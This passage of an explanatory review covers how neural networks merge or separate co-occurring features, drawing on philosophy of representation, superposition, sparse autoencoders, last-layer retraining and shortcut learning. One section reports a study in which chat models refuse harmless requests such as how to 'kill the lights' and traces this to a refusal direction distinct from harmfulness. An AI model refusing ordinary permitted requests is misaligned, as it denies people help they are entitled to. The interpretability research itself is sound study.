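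In one task, a person watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of some dots, but perhaps only a few of those parts affect the judgement. Neuroscientists credit one area of the monkey's brain with representing motion partly because intervening on that area changes the monkey's decisions. Researchers can likewise alter a signal inside an artificial network and see whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the signal in the way they suppose.

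According to Baker and colleagues, when a person or a robot reaches for an object and grasps only air, some internal state has probably affected later processing as if an object were there. The hub network makes the same kind of error when it predicts vanadium for an egg that contains palladium. But errors can also arise when later stages misuse accurate information. People who put on prism glasses, which shift or flip what they see, at first reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system preserves the information about where it is. A failure rate includes both kinds of error, so a high rate does not show which part of the system to repair.

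Behaviour in crossed cases also provides some evidence about which features a system uses. In studies that the same review describes, frogs attacked cardboard cutouts that resembled worms only in general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog's prey detection uses only those features, provided that frogs process such unnatural objects by the same mechanism as real prey. The same caution applies when networks are tested on unusual images.

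Correlation alone is weak evidence that a network uses a property, especially in large models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a chosen property grows with the size of the model. Someone who searches a large network for a signal that correlates with vanadium may therefore find one that plays no part in how the network sorts eggs.

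### Objections to calling it an assumption

A network's concept is a column of numbers. It asserts nothing, so nobody can ask the network to defend or withdraw a claim, as they could ask a person who assumes that swans are white. This is a good reason to deny that the network has beliefs or commitments, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison with human assumptions, because people also rely on things they have never asserted or even thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that whether an action succeeds depends on things like gravity and the concentration of oxygen, about which the person may have no beliefs.

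This reply needs a limit on which conditions count as assumptions. The factory's sorting also depends on gravity and electricity, and it would be odd to say that the blegg signal presupposes either. Some philosophers have proposed a restriction for animal signals that helps here, which is to count only the conditions specific to the signal, meaning those the system doesn't need when the signal is absent. The factory needs electricity whichever bin an object goes into, but it needs an object to contain vanadium only when the signal sends the object to the vanadium bin.

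A stronger objection concerns networks that follow a single feature. Suppose a network labels any photograph with grass in it "cow". One could say that it is a grass detector and assumes nothing about cows. Its last layer produces a score for label number 17, for example, and the developers have written "cow" next to that number. The assumption would then lie in the dataset, where every cow appears with grass, or with the developers who named the output or the people who act on it.

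Whether the network itself assumes anything about cows depends on where the step from grass to cows takes place. If an app shows the word "grass" whenever the detector responds, nobody assumes anything about cows. If the app shows the word "cow" and a farmer counts the herd by it, the label and the farmer supply the assumption. If the same signal drives a robot that delivers water to cattle, the assumption is part of the machine, because the robot takes water to empty fields without any person drawing a conclusion, and changing the label to "grass" would make no difference. Similarly, in the hub network, the step from "egg-shaped" to "contains vanadium" happens between the nodes, whether or not anyone calls the hub "blegg".

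Supervised training also gives an output a standard of success that doesn't depend on its name. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that internal states can acquire functions through learning and design as well as evolution. The developers adjusted score 17 to match their labels for cows, so its function is arguably to track cows, even if it responds only to grass. But this applies directly only to outputs, because the labels don't specify what each internal signal should do. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers an assumption inside the network from the wrong answers alone. If only the network's last step connects grass to "cow", the false step is in that connection, and the grass signal is not a bundle.

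A network's concept can contain an assumption even if, as critics may object, networks hold degrees and not rules. A hub with a value of 4/9 seems unlike the belief that all swans are white, but a person's concept can also hold "by default", as Brandom allows. The failure rate requires only some threshold above which later stages act on the signal. Even a network that outputs probabilities can have an assumption. Suppose it has learned to give blue eggs a 98 per cent chance of containing vanadium, which was exactly right in training. With the new supplier the right figure is 65 per cent, but the network still outputs 98. Its assumption is that the proportion will stay the same, and this makes its estimate wrong by 33 percentage points.

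Finally, people can state an assumption and drop it. Someone who hears about black swans can stop inferring that same day that a swan-shaped bird is white. A network may keep making the inference until developers retrain or edit it, and a language model printing "some swans are black" doesn't by itself show that its other computations have stopped relying on the colour. People don't always drop assumptions so easily either. Yudkowsky suggests that workers would probably not notice that sea-blue objects never glow if these were scattered among a hundred other bleggs and rubes, but might notice if they saw twenty sea-blue objects together with the light off. He also describes people who know every property of an object and still want to ask whether it is really a blegg.

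People therefore often need someone else to point out an assumption, and networks might always need this. Unlike a network, though, a person who has understood the point can usually make the correction without outside help. The comparison between people and networks is more accurate about how an assumption enters a concept and later fails than about how people revise their concepts.

### The frog and the fly

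If we call a signal's assumption false, it seems we should be able to say what the signal represents and what it wrongly adds. But when two features have always occurred together, it may be impossible to tell which one the signal represents.

The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the problem in 1986 with ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tiny magnets inside them respond to magnetic north and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The history of the bacteria fits two descriptions of what the tiny magnets are for. If their function is to indicate sediment without oxygen, they have misrepresented the way there. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly and the bacteria were unlucky.

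Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, makes the same kind of argument about a frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that in the frog's environment all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies then brings in exactly as much food as snapping at small, dark, moving things. To decide which of the two evolution selected the frog to catch, we would have to know which frogs would have done well in a world where most flying dots were air-gun pellets, but natural selection worked only on frogs in the actual world.

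Fodor contrasts this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. Even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, there is a fact about what she selects for, because she has the money in mind and may know nothing about the roots. Natural selection has no mind, so it has no intentions. Fodor writes only about evolution, but network training combines both cases. Developers who want a cow classifier have a goal in mind, as the grandmother does, but the learning algorithm is like natural selection, and the developers' intention affects it only through the labels.

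*Darwin and Disjunction* disputes the argument about frogs. It argues that a representational state counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that theories of how animals search for food depend on this. Catching flies solves the problem of hunger because flies are food, and describing them as "small dark things" does not say that they are food.

Most replies come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state represents by the function it has acquired. Ruth Millikan bases the state's meaning on the system that uses it. The frog's tongue and muscles feed the frog only when the signal coincides with food, so on her account the signal means that there is frog food. Karen Neander focuses instead on what causes the state. The frog's visual system has never been able to detect nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected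 it for doing so, and she concludes that the signal means roughly that something small, dark and moving is there. The two theories therefore describe a crossed case differently.

| View of the frog's signal | What it represents | When the frog snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | the signal is false |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | the signal is true, but the action fails |
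| No single content | several candidates | true for some candidates, false for others |

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to test these theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski finds Millikan's interpretation hard to believe, because the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

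The kimu's brain state has the structure of a presupposition. Red triggers it, but the use that preserved it requires that no snorf be present. With the red flag, red appears where there is a snorf, and the kimu walk into danger. Millikan and Neander would both predict this, but they disagree about whether the brain state was false or the kimu acted disastrously on a true one.

Another option is to accept that some states have no single content. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having two or more different contents. The set of these candidate contents is the representation's "indeterminacy profile", and it can be narrow. The frog's signal may be indeterminate between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing", but unrelated contents are ruled out. An indeterminate theory can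 still allow for error, because a signal is wrong on every reading if it occurs when nothing present fits any of its candidate contents.

Researchers can narrow the candidates more easily for a network than for a frog. They can show the network a cow on sand and a field without cows, and they can retrain it on different data to see what it would have learned. If the network responds only to grass, the signal's content is "grass" on Neander's approach, because the network was never sensitive to cows. If cows and grass each trigger the signal, sensitivity does not decide between them, and the signal may mean "cow or grass", which would be true whenever either was present.

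The result would be unhelpful for somebody who wants to find cows. Baker and colleagues discuss a human parallel, in which people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose the brain area that responds to faces responds to such outlets in exactly the same way. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, the area would represent "a face or an outlet", and its response to an outlet would not be a mistake. We can say that the area misrepresents the outlet only if we add that its task is to identify other people.

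### Whether "false assumption" is the right description

Researchers can measure the failure rate without settling what a signal represents. What triggers the signal and how later layers use it are both causal facts. Researchers can test the first with new inputs and the second by changing the signal. The task determines the required property. With all three, they can write down the sentence "whatever triggers this signal contains vanadium" and check whether it is true of a given population. If some objects in that population trigger the signal but contain no vanadium, the sentence is false, whether one agrees with Millikan or Neander about what the signal represents.

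In that sense, "false assumption" is accurate, provided that "false" describes the sentence that states the assumption and not necessarily the signal. People wrote that sentence, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. "Assumption" here means only something that a process relies on, as when an engineer says that a bridge's design assumes light traffic.

The description does not work when nobody can say what the use requires. This can easily happen with a signal in the middle of a network, which may feed many later computations that have no names or labels. If cows and grass always appeared together in training, the use might require cows, grass, both or either, and each choice gives a different failure rate. It is then more accurate to say that the network depends on an untested co-occurrence.

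## Whether a network merges features that co-occur

A network that labels an empty field "cow" may have merged cows and grass into one representation, or it may represent them separately and base its label on the grass. The second problem is easier to fix because developers only have to change how the output uses the representations and don't have to teach the network anything new about cows.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them. Researchers therefore have to examine or alter the network's internal activity.

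### Two features on one direction

The simplest case of merging is a layer that has only one direction for two features. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a photograph contains a cow and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains grass, and let both be 0 otherwise. The direction halfway between the two features is $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it a length of 1. The layer keeps one number, $h = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the best reconstruction of the input from that number is

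$$\hat{x} = h\,u = \left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)$$

| Photograph | Input | $h$ | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cow on sand | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Grass without a cow | (0, 1) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

For a cow on sand, the layer represents both cow and grass at half strength, even though there is no grass. Grass without a cow produces the same value of $h$, so later layers cannot use $h$ to distinguish the two cases.

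If the training data contain no crossed cases, merging the features produces no reconstruction error, so training does not push the layer to separate them. Merging can still give a lower total error when there are some crossed cases. If they make up a share $c$ of the inputs, merging gives an average error of $c/2$. A second direction would remove this error, but the layer could instead use that direction for an unrelated feature. Suppose this feature appears in a share $r$ of the inputs, and leaving it out adds an error of 1 each time it appears. Merging cows with grass and using the second direction for the unrelated feature is then better whenever $c/2 < r$. For example, if crossed cases make up 2 per cent of inputs and the unrelated feature appears in 10 per cent, merging gives an average error of 0.01, while leaving out the unrelated feature gives 0.10.

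Elhage, Hume and colleagues described this kind of collapse in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in small networks trained to compress lists of features and reconstruct them. When a network had room for only one of two correlated features, it represented their sum and ignored their difference. When it had more room, it tended to represent correlated features at right angles to each other. Co-occurrence therefore reduces the information lost by merging, but whether a network merges two features also depends on how much room it has.

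### Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

Nobody knows in advance which directions a large network uses, so researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that they train on the activity of one layer. Its encoder turns the activity $a$ into a long list of numbers $f_i$, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. Its decoder has one direction for each latent and rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the active latents. In the standard version, training minimises

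$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, with the constant $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. The hope is that each latent will correspond to one feature.

An autoencoder may itself create a latent that responds to both cows and grass, so such a latent does not by itself show that the network merged the two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an autoencoder with only one latent on artificial activity in which two features were perfectly separate, with directions at right angles.

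When the two features occurred independently, the latent represented only the more common one. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second was merely more likely with the first (20 per cent, against 10 per cent without it), the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the second was less likely with the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't fix this. An autoencoder with two latents separated the features in the last two cases.

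Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". As in the cow example, reconstructing two features imperfectly can give a lower average error than reconstructing one perfectly. To look for hedging in real language models, they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents should change more along the directions of the new latents than along random directions. They tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but all of them showed some.

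Adding latents worsens a different error, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate when a more specific one does. For example, a latent for cities in the United States may not activate for New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. The sparsity penalty causes this error, since it is lower when one latent activates than when two do.

The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to merge features that always occur together, even if the network keeps them apart. Suppose a network represents cows and grass by two directions of length 1 at right angles, but every photograph used to train the autoencoder contains both or neither. Two separate latents would rebuild the activity for a cow on grass with a total latent activity of 2. A single latent on the diagonal would rebuild it equally well with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty would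 favour the merged latent. A merged latent is therefore weak evidence that the network merges features, unless the autoencoder had enough latents and its training data included examples of each feature without the other.

### Retraining only the last layer

A more direct test follows from the table of reconstructions. Researchers can freeze all but the last layer of a trained network, then train a new last layer on data in which all four combinations of the features are equally common. If the network represents the two features separately, the new layer can learn to use the right one. If it has merged them completely into one signal, any rule that uses only this signal must give the same answer for both crossed cases, a cow on sand and grass without a cow. These need different answers, so accuracy on one of them will be zero.

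Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of networks trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 4,555 pictures match the bird to its usual background and 240 do not. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst of the four groups of bird and background was 74.9 per cent. Retraining the last layer raised it to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with blond men making up 1 per cent of the data, accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. These networks had not merged the features, because a new last layer could not have separated merged features.

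Waterbirds has some crossed cases in its training set, so Kirichenko and colleagues also made versions of that set with different proportions of these cases. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
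| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row saw no crossed cases in this training set and did badly on them. But without a background to mislead it, the network recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have learned to distinguish birds from backgrounds there.

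An experiment with networks trained from scratch avoids this problem. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, and in training both halves predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the digit and scored 0 per cent in the worst group. When the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, a probe trained on balanced data could still identify it with high accuracy. The networks had therefore learned a second feature even though it was perfectly correlated with the first and they didn't need it.

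This failed when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck. The probe could identify the vehicle well at a correlation of 99 per cent, but not at 100 per cent. The network had probably hardly learned to represent the vehicles, since the digit was enough to get the answer. So besides merging two features or representing them separately, a network may barely learn one of them. A new last layer cannot fix this, because the missing feature is not there for it to use.

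Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem usually lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. They cite a later study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. But in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer on medical data can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

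The original paper also reports a case where retraining the last layer only partly fixed the problem. When an object's shape and surface texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with the usual textures removed raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent. Networks can therefore store features separately to different degrees, and a feature can be distinct enough for a new last layer to detect but too weak for it to rely on.

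### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together in training. In the terms used for concepts, harmfulness is the ground and refusal is the consequence. Earlier studies had found a direction inside language models that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

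They recorded activity at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that a chat program adds to every request. The crossed cases were harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the request, activity in these cases mostly resembled activity for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, it came to resemble activity for other requests with the same outcome, accepted or refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

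They then calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, measured at the end of the request. They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones, measured at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. This number alone is not decisive, because the directions come from different points in the prompt and could differ for that reason.

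Altering the activity gave stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues separately added each direction to Llama 3's activity on harmless requests, and the model refused up to 94 per cent of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Because both directions could lead to refusal, the next test needed a situation in which they would have different effects.

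For this test, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer was "No", a word that also begins many refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". If a single signal represented both harmfulness and refusal, adding either direction should have had the same effect.

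This is good evidence that these models do not merge harmfulness with refusal, but it does not show what happens when two features always co-occur. Language models are trained on a lot of text about harm before developers train them to refuse requests, so they could have learned to represent harmfulness first. The result does show that a model can keep separate representations of a reason and the response based on it, even after developers train it to connect them. When such a model refuses a harmless request, it may still represent the request internally as harmless, in which case the fault lies in what leads to the refusal.

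### Mixing without a spurious correlation

Neurons can also mix features that are uncorrelated in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trace this to how most neurons respond to their inputs. A common type, called a ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. During training, an example changes the neuron's weights only if the neuron's output for that example is positive.

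In a simplified version of their argument, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input is $x = y\,m + b$. Here $m$ is the direction of the feature that determines the label, and $b$ is the direction of a background feature that appears equally often with both labels. For a neuron that pushes the output towards $+1$, each example on which it is active changes the weights in the direction $y\,x$:

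$$y = +1:\quad m + b \qquad\qquad y = -1:\quad -(-m + b) = m - b$$

A linear neuron never switches off, so it learns from both kinds of example, and the changes add up to $2m$ because the background cancels out. But a ReLU neuron in such a network comes to respond almost only to examples with one label. If that label is $+1$, the neuron receives only the change $m + b$, so it learns the background along with the useful feature, even though the background doesn't help predict the label.

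The mixture does no harm while backgrounds stay the same. Suppose the neuron adds the strengths of the two features, and the useful feature has a strength of 1. With a background of 0.5, the neuron outputs 1.5. If the background changes to $-1$, the neuron outputs 0, although the useful feature is as strong as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a two-layer ReLU network reaches almost no error on data like its training data but still has a large error when the background shifts. They also prove that linear networks do not mix the features this way.

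Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. They trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, an image model that copes well with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar kinds of pictures, but on variants of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Feature contamination could explain this, but so could other differences in training. In another experiment, they added red pixels unrelated to the label around the edges of small photographs. After training, images of what the network's neurons responded to showed clear differences in colour.

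Contamination matters for the comparison with concepts because balancing the training data would not prevent it. However, a layer may still distinguish two features that one of its neurons mixes. Other neurons may mix them in different proportions, and a later layer could then separate them.

Vision encoders, the networks that turn images into representations for other tasks, carry information about camera settings and image compression, although they are not trained to identify cameras. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) attributes these traces to ordinary spurious correlations that people cannot see. In a large collection of web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. If this is right, the traces are not another case of mixing without correlation.

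To test the explanation, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varied how strongly the settings correlated with the labels. When the settings were random, a probe could predict them from the trained network about as well as guessing. As the correlation grew, the probe improved and the settings interfered more with recognition. When the correlation was perfect, photographs from two classes were almost completely mixed in a plot of the network's representations and grouped by compression instead. Adding a linear transformation after training made the classes easier to separate again, so the network had kept some information about the objects.

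### Fractured and entangled representations

A network may also do the opposite of merging and represent one feature in several unconnected ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce both faults. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, networks split single concepts into redundant pieces (fracture) and let things that should be independent influence each other (entanglement). In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

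Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can also display each neuron's activity as an image. One network, which drew a roughly symmetrical skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used the usual training method, which reduces error step by step, to teach a second network with the same layers to draw the same skull.

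The two skulls looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. The Picbreeder network's neurons showed symmetrical patterns from early on, with separate neurons for parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed an irregular patchwork and no symmetry until its final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The disorder remained when the researchers looked for features in directions that don't line up with single neurons, and when they varied the weights along random directions.

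These are tiny networks that each learned one picture, and the evidence for large models is much thinner. In one example, the language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three trials. This suggests that its method of adding depended on what it was counting. However, the example covers only six trials on a model from 2020, and the wrong answers could have other causes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer as models grow, but argue that the fracture could remain inside a model whose answers are all correct.

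If large networks do have fractured concepts, testing one representation of a cow would not be enough. A network could have one cow signal that is independent of grass and another that has merged with it, and could use them for different tasks. Last-layer retraining could then succeed by using the independent signal while the merged one still affected other outputs.

Replies to the hypothesis have mostly focused on when the problem occurs and how to avoid it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that ordinary training can find well-organised solutions to the picture task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links how a network organises its features to how much it forgets when it learns something new.

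In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom were among the hypothesis's original proposers, changed the training method instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity and rewarded the first for being easy to compress, reasoning that regular patterns compress better. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular representations. On a modular arithmetic task, where a network usually memorises the training examples long before it can solve new ones, the fastest version of the method needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. Faster learning is consistent with better-organised features, but it does not directly measure whether the network keeps distinct features apart.

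## Which of two co-occurring features a network relies on

Even when a network represents two features separately, its answers often depend on only one of them. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks favour the same features quite consistently, so it may be possible to predict what a network's concept will assume. Later research explains part of this pattern.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. Researchers first used it to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, a classifier could tell white swans from bears with a single threshold on colour and would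 fail only on polar bears. Shape would be almost perfectly accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which each example was a list of numerical features. One simple feature was positive for the first class and negative for the second, so a single threshold separated the classes. The values of each of the other, more complex features fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Any one feature was enough to determine the label. To see which features the networks relied on, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. When the simple feature was left out of the data, the networks learned the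 complex ones perfectly.

The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In one experiment, the simple feature allowed 95 per cent accuracy and each complex feature, now with seven bands, allowed 100 per cent. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 5 per cent of new examples wrong. The images of digits above vehicles, described earlier, also come from this research. One of the networks that ignored the vehicles identified them with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

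These results come from datasets built to have one simple feature and several complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers rely on such datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is hard, for example, to count the pieces in the boundary that separates images of cows from images of camels.

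How simple a feature is also depends on the network. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that networks of a fixed size relied more on a spurious feature as the intended decision boundary became more complex, and that larger networks relied on it less. When the task was easy, a strong dependency between the two features was not enough to make a network use the spurious one.

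### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability depends partly on the feature's simplicity, but also on its size and strength.

They generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut and a core feature. The sign of each number matched the label with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. They mixed both numbers into a list of 100 values and varied each feature's availability in two ways. Amplification multiplied a feature's contribution by a constant, while nesting passed it through random layers that the network had to undo. Relying partly on a less predictive feature can be statistically correct, so they compared each network's reliance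 with that of the best possible classifier.

When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a feature that was less predictive. For example, they relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85 per cent of the time when it was amplified 64 times as much as one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Extra layers made this bias worse, and networks without nonlinear units had relatively little of it.

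Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer ReLU networks. Let $a_i$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ a number that increases with its predictivity. The network's output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A predictivity of 85 per cent corresponds to $\mu = 1.04$, and 90 per cent to $\mu = 1.28$. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once its amplification is about $1.28/1.04 \approx 1.23$ times that of the more predictive one. The rule depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In a linear network, the same analysis gives no difference in sensitivity, whatever the amplifications.

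In pictures, a feature's area acts like amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and the network relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks classified birds on the wrong background more accurately when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. These changes didn't alter the correlation between birds and backgrounds, so counting the four combinations of bird type and background isn't enough to predict which feature a network will use.

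A network's preference between two features is partly visible before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments in which two features, chosen from colour, shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. Probes identified colour more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture, in both trained and untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less preferred feature harder to identify than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

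### Why gradient descent learns the easier feature first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this happens in one artificial problem. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label $y$ is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, the crossed cases. The other values are random.

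| First value | Second value | Label | Third value, usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first value on its own says nothing about the label, because it is $+1$ in one row with each label. The same is true of the second value. Only the third value has an average relationship with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_3] = (1-\lambda) - \lambda = 1 - 2\lambda$$

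If 10 per cent of examples are crossed cases, the last average is 0.8. At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to zero and every example has about the same influence on the weights. The examples therefore push the weight on the third value in a consistent direction. The first two values have an effect only through the bend in the ReLU, and this effect is small until a neuron's weights partly match the XOR rule.

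Let $w_{\text{sp}}$ be the size of a neuron's weight on the spurious feature and $w_{\text{sig}}$ the size of its weights in the direction useful for XOR. With learning rate $\eta$ and initial weights of total size $\theta$, the changes at each early step are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\Delta w_{\text{sp}} \approx \eta\,(w_{\text{sp}} + \theta) \qquad\qquad \Delta w_{\text{sig}} \lesssim \eta\left(w_{\text{sig}} + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

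Both features can grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 100 for an input with $d = 10{,}000$ values. After a short first phase, the network's answer matches the third value for almost every input.

The spurious feature then slows the learning of XOR in two ways. First, the network already classifies the ordinary examples confidently, so their influence on the weights shrinks roughly as $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance of the output from zero on the correct side. At a margin of 3, about 5 per cent of that influence remains. Second, a neuron learns XOR mainly from inputs near the point where it switches on, and a large weight on the spurious feature moves most inputs away from that point.

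Crossed cases still push the network towards XOR because it gets them wrong, but the theorem assumes they are so rare that their share shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. Under this and other conditions, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and 0 per cent on crossed cases. By then, the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

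For a fixed share of crossed cases, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron, but no full proof. In the calculation, the XOR feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

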